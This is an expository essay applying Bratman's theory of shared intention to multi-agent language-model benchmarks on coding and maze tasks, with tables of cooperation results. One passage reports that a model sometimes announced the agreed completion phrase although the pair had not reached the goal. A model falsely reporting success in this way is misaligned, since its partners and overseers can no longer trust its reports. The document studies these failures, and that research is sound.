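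The link between the agents' intentions can rest on desirability, feasibility or obligation, and different changes would break each kind. Two people moving a piano are linked by feasibility because neither could manage alone, so one who is handed a hoist may carry on without the other. Romeo's link to Juliet rests on desirability, since he wants the result only with her and would not accept a substitute. If the link rests on obligations created by assurances, it may break when one party releases the other.

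Bratman's 2014 definition adds that the dependence must be based on knowledge. Each party must know whether the other still has the intention, and rationally continue or stop in response. If a harness shuts down two agents at the same moment, both stop, but neither has responded to the other.

### A goal that has to be called off openly

The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a formal account of commitment at about the same time as Bratman's early papers on shared intention. Their 1990 paper on individual intention includes a robot called Willie, on which van Zee and colleagues modelled their robot Bobby. *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque's 1991 paper, extends their account to groups through the joint persistent goal.

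Let x and y be the agents, p the result they want, and q the reason they want it. BEL means believes, GOAL means has as a goal, and MB means that x and y mutually believe something: both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ "always". The definition first needs a weak goal for each agent:

WG(x) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(p))]
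∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(□¬p))]
∨ [BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(¬q))]

An agent with a weak goal is either still trying to achieve p, or has concluded that p is achieved, impossible or no longer needed and is trying to make this mutually believed. The agents have a joint persistent goal when

MB(¬p) ∧ MB(GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p))
∧ UNTIL(MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), MB(WG(x) ∧ WG(y))).

The agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They also continue to believe that both have the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or pointless. Suppose a user tells one coding agent that nobody needs the two sorting options any more. That agent has no reason to keep programming, but it still has the goal of letting its partner know, so it should send a message rather than simply stop.

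Such a message is an observable counterpart of persistence. Bratman requires each party to know whether the other still intends that they J, and an agent in a sealed container can know this only from what reaches its prompt. Bratman's parties may stop when either changes their mind, but a change of mind is not among the reasons for dropping a joint persistent goal. The formal definition of a joint persistent goal tests persistence but not interlocking, because it leaves open how the agents achieve p. The driver with a passenger in the trunk could therefore satisfy it.

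A status message is weak evidence that an agent intends the joint result if the prompt required the message, as CooperBench's prompt requires a summary before an agent stops. An unrequested warning that the partner's remaining work has become useless is better evidence, especially if the warning can no longer help the sender's own feature.

### The goal in the prompt

A developer can give an agent the goal "my feature works" or the goal "both features work". CooperBench is closer to the first, because each agent sees only its own feature's description. An agent may infer that it should care about the partner's feature, but nobody has assigned it that goal. If it ignores the partner's option, the assignment may be as much the cause as any inability to form a joint aim.

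Zhu, one of the researchers, suggested a different cause in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI). The models' training may teach them not to use language socially. CooperBench doesn't compare models with different training, so this is a conjecture.

A fair test of the goal would change only the assignment and keep the task, the message channel and the scoring fixed. One condition of the ParallACT experiments partly does this by telling agents to solve both tasks together. Even a clear effect would bear only on the first of Bratman's conditions, because an agent told to make both features work can still write both itself and overwrite its partner's version. To test interlocking, an experimenter could show the agent that its partner has a sound plan for the partner's own option, then check whether the agent leaves that part to the partner.

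### Two agents, one maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents on a task that neither could easily complete alone. They tested 32 language models. Each agent received a text map of the same six-by-six maze. About 30% of the cells were walls, and a solution typically took seven to nine steps. Each map hid half of the cells, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before it counted, could make only one move at a time, and had up to 50 turns. They could use any message format.

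The researchers first gave each model the whole maze, then both half-maps, and finally paired it with a copy of itself that held the other half. They ran 100 trials in each setting. Another model, gpt-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the conversation. A run succeeded if the route reached the goal. The researchers also gave partial credit. If the shortest route has length *a* and the agents end *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

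With the full map, half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps on their own. Virtually all did worse when a copy of themselves held the other half, which is what the researchers call the collaboration gap. Its size varied greatly:

| Model paired with its own copy | Mean partial-credit score | Runs that reached the goal |
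|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 (OpenAI) | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini (xAI) | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.88 | 66% |
| claude-opus-4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 (Anthropic) | 0.48 | 23% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.39 | 1% |

Many of the weaker pairs' failures look like misunderstandings between agents that were both trying to solve the maze, so the gap doesn't show that these pairs lacked a joint aim. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, includes a conversation between two copies of grok-3. One agent names cells by row and then column without saying so, while the other gives the column first. The second agent therefore reports a wall at (1,2), where the first agent's map shows a path. The first agent accepts the correction, apologises, and agrees to move down to (2,1), which is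 the wall in its own numbering.

Even ideal reasoners with the same aim can fail if their messages carry too little information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who must choose between actions 0 and 1. Alice sees two coin flips, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Each flip is +1 or −1, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

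½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.45, so action 0 is better. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her. She arrives at 0.70 and proposes action 1. Bob infers b₁ from her proposal, arrives at 0.55, and also proposes action 1. He would have done so whatever b₂ was, so Alice learns nothing from his proposal and keeps her choice. In this example, agents who exchange only proposed actions pick the worse one in a quarter of cases. If they exchange probabilities, Alice can infer b₂ from Bob's 0.55 and work out the correct 0.45.

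Shi and colleagues then tried both kinds of message with language models on the maze task. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than proposed actions, but correcting them for systematic errors consistently improved the pairs' decisions. Changing the messages improved the results, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from communication.

How the agents use their partner's knowledge is better evidence about interlocking than their score. Successful models generally shared their maps in the first few turns and made sure their partner understood the coordinates. Many smaller models never shared their maps and asked about individual cells as they went. Davidson and colleagues had two models annotate conversations from 53 pairings for signs such as sharing maps, merging them and agreeing on start and goal. Pairings with more of these signs scored higher, with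 a correlation of 0.69. The analysis is observational, and stronger models may both share more and navigate better, but the link remained in a further analysis that adjusted for model strength.

An agent that shares its map gives its partner's planning a role in the result, unlike the driver with a passenger in the trunk. But every move needs the partner's agreement, and the partner has the missing cells, so an agent that cared only about its own progress would also have reason to share. Behavior in the maze therefore can't show whether an agent intends "we reach the goal" or intends "I reach the goal" and knows that it needs help.

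A few runs did separate the two aims by accident. The prompt introduced a collaborative game played "together with another agent" but then described "your task" and "your map", so it was unclear whether the two agents moved one marker or one each. In a conversation between two copies of claude-sonnet-4, one agent announced that it was moving down. The other acknowledged this, asked what the first could see from there, and moved right. Both wanted to reach the goal and they exchanged information, but they had split up to explore separately. Davidson and colleagues regard this as a reasonable reading of unclear instructions, although their grader counted it as a failure. In Blomberg's terms, the two no longer had a single end to contribute to, though each could use what the other reported seeing.

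### When the partner stops

Persistence is harder to find in these runs. If one agent in the maze stopped cooperating, the other could make no further legal moves, so the rules create interdependence based on feasibility. An agent that gave up in this situation might have had a joint intention that lapsed, or might have had nothing left to do.

Some behaviour in the maze study bears on the joint persistent goal. Stepping into a wall ends the game, and Davidson and colleagues show pairs of gemini-2.5-pro and claude-sonnet-4 agents recognising in conversation that they have made a fatal error. The agents make the failure known to each other, as the definition requires. Cohere's model command-a, however, sometimes wrote the agreed completion phrase when the pair had not reached the goal. The harness ended the conversation at that phrase, so the partner had no chance to object and the announcement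 did not establish a mutual belief that they had succeeded.

The researchers also replaced partners partway through, a method they call relay inference. A strong model, o3, started the conversation with a weaker one, and then another copy of the weaker model took o3's place. A single opening message from o3 improved the result substantially. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had talked for some time helped less. The remaining agent carried on with the task after the swap, but this is poor evidence about persistence, because the published prompts don't mention a replacement and the agent therefore had no reason to think its original partner had gone.

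To test persistence, the experimenter therefore has to tell the agent that its partner has given up, and leave it able and permitted to finish alone. If an agent on the Jinja2 task then writes both options, it has kept the joint result as its goal, but its intention did not depend on the partner's. A developer may well prefer that agent. An agent that stops combining the options, or first asks the partner whether the joint version is still wanted, comes closer to Bratman's condition. The experimenter should also run a version in which the partner falls silent without saying it has given up, because an agent cannot respond to a withdrawal it hasn't learned of.

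## Meshing subplans: whether the agents' plans can be carried out together

Two people can each intend a joint result, count on each other for it, and still have plans that conflict. Suppose they intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it red all over and the other blue all over. Either could carry out their own plan alone, but they can't carry out both.

In his 2014 book, quoted in *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, Bratman defines subplans as meshing when it is possible that "all of these sub-plans taken together be successfully executed". If A and B stand for carrying out the two subplans, and ◇ for "it is possible that", the subplans mesh when ◇(A ∧ B). The painters' plans, like Bobby's two purchases, are possible separately but not together, so they satisfy only ◇A ∧ ◇B.

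### Actual mesh, intended mesh and staying out of the way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses green and purple paint in its version of the story, concludes that the two painters don't seem to share an intention to paint the house. Bratman requires the parties to intend that their subplans mesh, so whether the painters share an intention should depend on how they would deal with the clash. A painter who plans to come back at night and cover the blue with red does not intend the subplans to mesh. If both painters want to settle on a colour they can both accept, they do intend this, and they can share an intention to paint the house while they are still arguing about the colour.

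Painters who intend to work together might never agree on a colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman's 1993 account seems to let people share an intention even if all their attempts to mesh their subplans fail. His 1992 account of shared activity is stricter, because it requires the parties' intentions to lead to the activity through mutual responsiveness. The painters would probably not meet that requirement.

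If two painters hired by different people both happen to bring red paint, their plans mesh, but neither treats the other's plan as a limit on their own. In Bratman's theory, this limit comes from what the encyclopedia calls a "bridge intention", which is each person's intention to act in accordance with the other's plans as well as their own. Someone who has this intention, knows the other person plans to use blue paint, and still plans to paint everything red has inconsistent plans, and so violates the ordinary norm that a person's own plans be consistent. The philosopher Abraham Roth agrees that people who act together must treat each other's plans as constraints, but doubts that a bridge intention explains why.

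Avoiding collisions is different from both actual and intended mesh. If the red painter works on Monday and the blue painter on Tuesday, neither gets in the other's way, but by Tuesday evening the red painter's plan has failed. Khatua and colleagues describe a similar CooperBench run in which git reported no conflicts but the merged module lacked the functions that one agent had added.

### Partial plans and the single pan

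The definition of mesh is easiest to apply to finished plans, but people usually start to cooperate before their plans are finished. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, addressed this with a formal model called SharedPlans. It revises Grosz and Sidner's 1990 model, which did not adequately handle incomplete plans or one agent's commitment to another's success. The new version is a specification for designers of cooperative agents, and Grosz and Kraus write that it has the features Bratman's 1992 account requires.

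The model describes a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions, organised around a recipe, which is a set of actions that together amount to doing the larger action. A group has a collaborative plan for an action when its members have:

1. a mutual belief about the recipe, which may be partial;
2. individual intentions that the group's action be done, and that their partners succeed in their parts;
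3. individual or collaborative plans for the parts.

In a full SharedPlan, the group has completely determined how to perform the action. In a partial SharedPlan, any part of the plan may be incomplete. For example, the members may know only some of the recipe, or may not have decided who will do a certain step. The model makes the same distinction for individual plans, because one member's part may also be unfinished.

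In the main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Both must know the details of the dessert plan, but Kate doesn't have to know how Dan makes lasagna. At some point she may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe. If there is only one pan, they can't both use it at once, so each must consider possible conflicts when choosing methods and resources, and tell the other if they notice one.

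A sensible test for unfinished plans like these is whether there is at least one way of completing both so that they can succeed together. Kate's mushroom puffs fit with Dan's lasagna as long as some recipe for the puffs leaves the pan free when Dan needs it. Each choice one cook makes may remove some of the other's options, so two plans that could have meshed at four o'clock may no longer be able to at five, even though neither cook has changed their mind.

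SharedPlans deals with this by having agents check a possible new intention against their existing commitments before they adopt it. Dan intends that Kate succeed with the appetizer, so a plan to use the pan when she needs it conflicts with one of his own intentions. He has the same reason to reject it as he would have to reject two incompatible plans of his own. Two cooks making dinner for separate households in one kitchen might also take turns with the pan, but without caring how the other's meal turns out. Grosz and Kraus therefore hold that avoiding conflicting actions is necessary for collaboration but not sufficient.

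A programming task given to an agent is also a partial plan. It states what the code must do but not how, and the agent completes the plan by writing the code. Two tasks can therefore be compatible even when the agents complete them in incompatible ways.

### ParallACT: paired tasks with a known joint solution

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark built around this possibility. It contains 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. In each pair, one task comes from an existing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is a request that a different developer might plausibly make about the same code. The researchers wrote 27 of the pairs by hand, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol generated the other 128 using those as examples.

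In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requirements change the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions doesn't work. For each pair, the researchers confirmed that a reference solution to either requirement passes that requirement's tests, that the two solutions fail the combined tests whether applied in turn or merged with git, and that a solution written for both requirements passes. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together, for example because one calls a function that the other supplies. Each reference solution fails an integration test alone, and the two together pass it.

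The researchers then varied when the agents worked and what they knew:

- A single agent received both requirements. In a variant, it had to delegate them to two subagents and write no code itself.
- Two agents took turns on the same files, either once each or twice each. Some could also see the history of earlier edits.
- Two agents worked at the same time on separate copies. Some did not know that the other existed, some knew but had no way to communicate, and some could send messages.
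- The messaging agents either communicated freely or had instructions to synchronise by announcing their plans and checking for replies at set points. The messages went through a shared file or through Redis, a database in which each agent had an inbox.
- In the "communication oracle" condition, each agent also saw its partner's requirement and an instruction to solve the two jointly.

The researchers tried three ways of combining the copies that agents had edited in parallel: concatenating the edits, a git merge, and the small merge-repair model from CooperBench. A pair succeeded if any of the three results passed all the scored tests. This makes some allowance for clashes that a later step could repair.

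### Two changes to one function

One contradictory pair of requirements concerns Ansible, a tool for administering many computers at once. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name, but it behaves differently under versions 2 and 3 of the Python programming language. Under requirement A, the function should behave the same in both versions and reject names with non-ASCII characters, such as "křížek", and reserved words, such as "True". Requirement B adds an option, `allow_dotted`, that makes the function accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar", if every part is a valid name.

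The two requirements are compatible. The joint solution, which is only a few lines long, adds the option, splits the text at the dots if the option is on, and applies A's stricter rules to each part.

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, solved this pair when one agent had both requirements. When two unaware agents worked in parallel, A's agent rewrote the function's body and kept its single input, while B's agent added `allow_dotted` on top of the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but A's had no `allow_dotted` option and B's still applied the old rules, which let "křížek" through. Git reported a conflict, and neither of the other ways of combining the edits passed the tests.

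Two agents working in turn succeeded every time in all eight versions of that setting. When B's agent went second, it added its option to A's new code. Agents working in parallel failed in every condition, even when they could send messages and see each other's requirement.

### Joint success

The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed the combined or integration tests. Opus ran on 85 of the 155 pairs (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). The other columns average six configurations that ran on all 155 pairs, which pair each of two harnesses (Codex and Claude Code) with GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen3.8 Flash Next, all of them open-weight models. The pairs Opus did not run on are harder on average, so its columns are not directly comparable with the others.

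| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Six open-weight configurations, contradictory | Six open-weight configurations, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| One agent directing two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Hand-off, A then B | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two turns each, A first | 50 | 80 | 52 | 70 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
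| Parallel, aware, no messages | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Free messages, shared file | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Synchronised messages, shared file | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Free messages, inboxes | 30 | 69 | 23 | 61 |
| Synchronised messages, inboxes | 32 | 77 | 28 | 64 |
| Communication oracle | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Opus succeeded statistically significantly less often with two unaware agents than with one, on both kinds of task. On contradictory tasks, its successes fell from 31 out of 50 to 8. Knowing about the partner did not significantly help Opus. Of the four messaging settings, only synchronised messages through inboxes did significantly better than no awareness, on contradictory tasks. In the larger sample of open-weight runs, messaging produced small but consistent gains.

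Coordination also increases token use. Mediratta and colleagues compared the settings by counting tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and weighting each output token five times as heavily as a fresh input token. On contradictory tasks, Opus used 2.23 times as many weighted tokens with synchronised messaging through inboxes as it did as a single agent with both requirements. A single hand-off used 1.18 times as many and succeeded more often. With hundreds of agents, however, each would have to wait for all the others, so hand-offs are practical only for small groups.

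### When both halves work

A low score could simply mean that the agents wrote bad code. To check this, the researchers tested each agent's half of a contradictory pair by itself. Among the unaware Opus agents, A's half passed its own tests in 68% of pairs, B's half in 92%, and at least one of them in 98%. Both halves therefore passed in

68% + 92% − 98% = 62%

of the pairs, or 31 out of 50. Only 8 merged versions passed, so in at least 23 pairs both agents had working code and the combination failed.

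The pattern was even clearer when each agent could run its own tests while it worked. Both halves passed in 49 of the 50 pairs, but the merged code passed in only 19. With DeepSeek V4 Flash in the Codex harness, every half passed its own tests, but only 33% of the merged versions succeeded. A single Opus agent that had both requirements and both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of contradictory pairs.

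In these cases, the subplans fail to mesh. Each half passes its own tests, so each subplan can succeed alone (◇A ∧ ◇B), and the joint solution shows that the requirements are compatible. But the subplans the agents completed could not succeed together under any of the three methods of combining them. Writing a joint version by hand afterwards would mean revising at least one of the subplans.

The number of failures that count as failures of mesh depends on how much detail belongs to a subplan. Among Opus's failed parallel runs on contradictory tasks, 58% had two working halves, and 98% of those produced a git conflict. Some agents had agreed on a correct design, so their plans meshed at that level, but their edits still conflicted because they used different variable names or quotation marks, or put imports in a different order. Ludwig's proposed margin for error would probably excuse these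 differences, but it would not excuse two incompatible versions of a function. The merge-repair model provides some of this margin. When the open-weight agents were unaware of each other, it raised their success on contradictory tasks from 9% to 19%. It has only half a billion parameters, and a stronger model might rescue more runs.

In 53% of failures on complementary tasks, by contrast, the code merged without a conflict, but the two halves used mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary from it. Neither has changed the other's lines, but the second agent's plan can't succeed alongside the first's.

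Knowing about each other was sometimes enough for the agents to avoid such a failure. In a pair based on the security tool Vuls, one agent had to make the program recognise a kind of network switch, and the other had to choose software labels based on the recognised hardware. When the second Opus agent didn't know about its partner, it also wrote the code for recognising the switch, and keeping both versions would have listed the hardware twice. When the agents knew about each other, the combined result passed even without messages.

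### A clean merge with stale prices

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, studied failures that remain after a clean merge. Their introductory example is a shop's price database. One programmer speeds up the program by saving a copy of each price looked up, and changes the existing update function to discard the copy when the price changes. Another, working in parallel, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes work alone, and git merges them without a conflict. But if a customer looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next customer still sees the saved price of 100.

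The researchers measured such interference by running the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code. Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F₁₂ the set that fails after the merge. The interference count is

Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|,

the number of tests that fail only when the changes are together.

Xia and colleagues first applied this to 417 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting) from Django, a framework for building websites. Agents rewrote the changes independently, in 834 runs. Only one run showed interference after the researchers corrected a testing mistake. Interference had seemed frequent at first because they had run each single change only on its own tests, so failures that a change caused by itself looked like effects of the merge.

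The corrected count may be too strict. A test for a new feature normally fails on a copy of the project that has only the other change, because that copy lacks the feature. The test then belongs to F₁ or F₂, so Δ leaves it out even if the merge breaks the feature. The original human changes passed all these tests when merged. This supports the researchers' explanation that review had already made those changes compatible, but it doesn't show that the agents' versions were equally compatible.

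In a second experiment, the researchers made the clash certain. A script changed one of 12 Django helper functions by renaming it, adding a required input or changing what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the helper. For example, the agent called `phone2numeric`, which turns letters in a phone number into digits, by its old name, which no longer existed after the merge. In 105 of 108 runs, the agent's code passed alone, merged cleanly and then failed.

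Mediratta and colleagues cite this work as finding interference in most tasks, but that is true only of the tasks with a scripted clash. ParallACT's pairs also come from a search for difficult cases, so neither benchmark measures how often agents' plans fail to mesh in ordinary work.

When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short, accurate message about the completed change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. In most runs, then, the agent could fit its work to another plan if it knew about that plan in time. This task was easier than what ParallACT requires, because the other change was already finished and only one party had to adapt.

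### What the agents' messages show about intended mesh

The Opus agents in ParallACT often had much less timely information. In the contradictory tasks, they sent a first message before editing anything in 79% of turns. But their partners left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% before making their own first edit. Another 29% arrived after the partner had finished. The figures for complementary tasks are similar. Agents tended to check for messages at the start and end of their work, so a partner often saw a plan only after choosing an incompatible one. By then the agents, like Kate and Dan, had fewer options left.

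The content of the messages was better than their timing. Mediratta and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 classify the conversations without knowing which runs had succeeded. Its classifications matched a human reader's on 90% of a sample of 30 conversations. When the agents had not seen each other's requirement, 88% of the conversations about contradictory tasks discussed the code that both had to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement on details such as names, inputs or who would edit what. For complementary tasks, the figures were 76% and 74%.

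The agents' instructions partly explain why they agree to use the same names, so such an agreement is weaker evidence that both intended their plans to mesh. Messaging agents had instructions to share their intentions, interfaces and assumptions, while synchronised agents had instructions to reconcile each significant change with their partner. On contradictory tasks, synchronised agents reached agreement in 72% of conversations and messaging agents in 46%.

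The agents' behavior after agreeing is better evidence. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs passed. The transcripts suggest that in many cases the agents tried to keep their commitments and failed, so a conflict doesn't necessarily mean the agreement was empty. Some agreed on a design and then both edited the same function, or one agent copied the other's implementation into its own version. An agent that copies its partner's design is trying to make the code consistent, but the result in git is two competing edits. The messaging prompts didn't mention that anyone would merge the two copies.

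In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code. Their plans didn't clash, but neither agent did a necessary step. In Bratman's terms, the plans lacked social means-end coherence. An intention to avoid conflicts would not prevent this, because the agents need to settle who will do the necessary step.

The communication oracle made this more likely. In all 48 conversations analysed for contradictory tasks, the agents reached an agreement, and in 85% they assigned the contested code to one agent. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since code that is easy to assign to one agent may also be easier to get right.

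### Hand-offs and overwritten work

When agents take turns, their plans can mesh without either agent intending it. The second agent finds the first one's code in the files and can treat it as part of the existing program, like a painter who finds one wall already red and buys more red paint. A task graph, which fixes the order in which agents do dependent tasks, can make their plans mesh in a similar way.

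The second agent sometimes removes the first one's work. On contradictory tasks, 79% of the lines the first agent added survived to the end, but in 23% of hand-offs the next agent overwrote its predecessor's work, removing at least half of what had just been added. The first agent's requirement passed in 37% of runs with such overwriting and 73% of runs without it. On complementary tasks, where the agents had less reason to change the same lines, overwriting occurred in 5% of hand-offs.

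Showing agents the edit history raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, although the researchers had expected it to help agents preserve each other's work. When each agent had two turns, the share of runs in which one agent restored code the other had removed rose from 15% to 39%. According to the transcripts, agents often compared the earlier edits with their own requirement and took them for a failed attempt to meet it. Agents that could not see who had written the code sometimes extended it instead of overwriting it.

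The frequent overwriting is weak evidence that the agents did not intend their plans to mesh. An agent with that intention should treat its partner's plan as a constraint, but the hand-off prompt did not mention that the earlier agent had a different requirement. It said only that another agent had worked in the repository and that the new agent should continue from there. Someone who is told to paint a house blue and finds it half red may reasonably conclude that the last painter misread the order. The overwriting shows that agents can destroy a compatible plan when they don't recognise it as one, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they recognised it.

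### Separate principals

A more general objection to ParallACT is that its agents may have had no joint activity for their subplans to serve. In the benchmark's scenario, two principals (the people on whose behalf the agents work) make separate requests without consulting each other. If so, the agents' failures would be like those of two painters hired by different people to paint the same house, and would not be evidence about shared intention.

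The objection is right about the unaware agents. They could not intend anything involving a partner they did not know about, so their results show only how often plans mesh when neither agent is trying to make them mesh. That rate is still a useful baseline for the other settings.

It is partly right about the agents that knew of each other. They were told in their prompt that another agent was working on "a related requirement" in the same repository, but not what that requirement was or that both requirements had to be met in the end. An agent could infer a joint aim, and the many agreements suggest that some did. But an agent that cared only about its own requirement would not have misunderstood its instructions.

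Agents with separate principals may still act jointly, since people who act together may have different reasons for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival parties that pass a law together, each for reasons that the other rejects. Two agents could likewise each serve their own principal and both intend that the program meet both requirements.

Only the communication oracle gave the agents this aim explicitly, in a prompt saying that someone would merge the changes and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. Opus then succeeded on 56% of contradictory tasks, significantly more than the 32% in its best ordinary messaging condition and not significantly less than the single agent's 62%. On complementary tasks, the rise from 77% to 83% was not significant. The open-weight configurations also improved on contradictory tasks, from 28% to 48%, but remained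 clearly below the single agent's 60%.

This improvement can't be attributed to the joint aim alone, because the prompt also revealed the partner's requirement, announced the merge, and gave the agents a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these changes could have helped, and the command by itself might have reduced the problem of unread messages. Still, the agents' plans meshed much more often once they had a joint aim and the information and tools to pursue it, so many of the failures in the other conditions don't show that the agents were unable to mesh their plans.

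Some of the successes involved less cooperation than they appear to. In the communication oracle, both halves of a contradictory pair passed their own tests in only 40% of cases, but the merged code passed in 56%, so in at least 8 of the 50 pairs the merged code worked although at least one half failed alone. In 15% of the conversations, or about seven, one agent implemented both requirements and the other withdrew, which could account for nearly all of these cases, although we would also expect such results if agents divided the work so that each relied on the other's part. An agent that withdraws has an empty subplan, which meshes with any plan that can succeed, so a researcher who uses mesh as evidence of shared intention should first check that both agents still have something to do.

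## Mutual responsiveness in intention: revising a plan in the light of a partner's plan

Mutual responsiveness in intention means that each agent changes its plan on learning of the other's. Two agents' plans can also fit together without it, because one agent withdrew or because their tasks never overlapped. Bratman ties this responsiveness to the joint activity, in which people treat success as a common standard that shapes what each of them plans next.

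### Uptake, revision and aim

Suppose one of the travellers to Boston has booked an evening flight and then learns that the other is taking the morning one. To be responsive, this traveller has to understand the other's plan and take it into account (uptake), then change the booking because of that plan (revision), and do so in order that the two of them travel together (aim). Switching to the morning flight because it is cheaper would not be a response to the other's plan, while switching to keep an eye on the other as a rival would be a response with a different aim.

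Ordinary norms of planning already call for this behaviour. Learning of a partner's plan is a good reason to reconsider one's own, and a traveller who intends that the two of them travel together would be inconsistent if they kept the evening booking.

We can turn this into a test. Let Y and Y′ be two plans that the partner might have, and let X(Y) be the plan an agent ends up with after learning of Y. If Y and Y′ call for different responses, then a responsive agent has

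X(Y) ≠ X(Y′),

and X(Y′) works better alongside Y′ than X(Y) would. The test covers uptake and revision, and it shows whether the revision helps, but an observer still has to infer the aim. For the responsiveness to be mutual, both agents have to pass, although on a given occasion only one of them may need to adjust.

Exchanging messages is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this test. An agent can learn its partner's plan from a file, and an agent that receives ten messages can still write the code it would have written anyway. Even an agent that says it agrees may not act on the agreement.

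### CooperBench: two agents against one

CooperBench is well suited to studying responsiveness because its agents can learn each other's plans only from messages and receive every message at their next step. ParallACT's agents, by contrast, read many messages late or never. Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents, with and without the message tool, to a single agent assigned both features. The table shows the percentage of the 652 tasks in which the final code passed the tests for both features.

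| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, while one agent working alone succeeded on nearly half. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but not on harder ones.

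The single agent has an advantage because it reads both descriptions and has nothing to merge. A pair could also score low because its agents are weak programmers. To rule this out, the conference version of the study looks at tasks where each agent can build its own feature when working alone. Khatua and colleagues report that even the best models still failed about half of these tasks as pairs.

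On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. We should expect some decline, because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeed independently and two both work in 68.6% of cases, each works about 83% of the time (√0.686). All three would then work 57% of the time, and all four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other more often.

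Some models spent up to a fifth of their steps sending messages, which were split roughly equally between plans, questions and updates. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it made no statistically significant difference to success for any of them.

The results at each merge stage show how both can be true. When the harness used only an ordinary git merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. When the harness could also try keeping both agents' lines, the pairs passed 26.7% without messages and 26.6% with them. The messages had mostly helped the agents avoid merge conflicts that a simple mechanical rule could resolve afterwards.

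The agents changed where they edited in response to each other, which requires some uptake of a partner's messages and some revision of their own plans, but the changes did little to improve the merged program. Messaging could have had a benefit that was hidden because every message uses up one of an agent's 100 actions. That is unlikely, since Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit.

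### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreement about which lines each agent edits, from semantic coordination, which is agreement about the values and behaviour of the code. They illustrate the difference with a failed run on the Jinja2 task. The two agents exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, almost all about locations. They correctly identified lines 1161 to 1230 as the contested region and agreed that the first agent would edit there first and that the second would put `reverse` directly after `case_sensitive`.

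This arrangement would suit two people who share a file, but the second agent was working on its own copy. That copy had no `case_sensitive` option for it to put its own option after, so it added both. It then reported that `case_sensitive` defaulted to True. The first agent had mentioned that the default should be False, to match the library's existing sorting function, and had written False in its own code. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the run failed.

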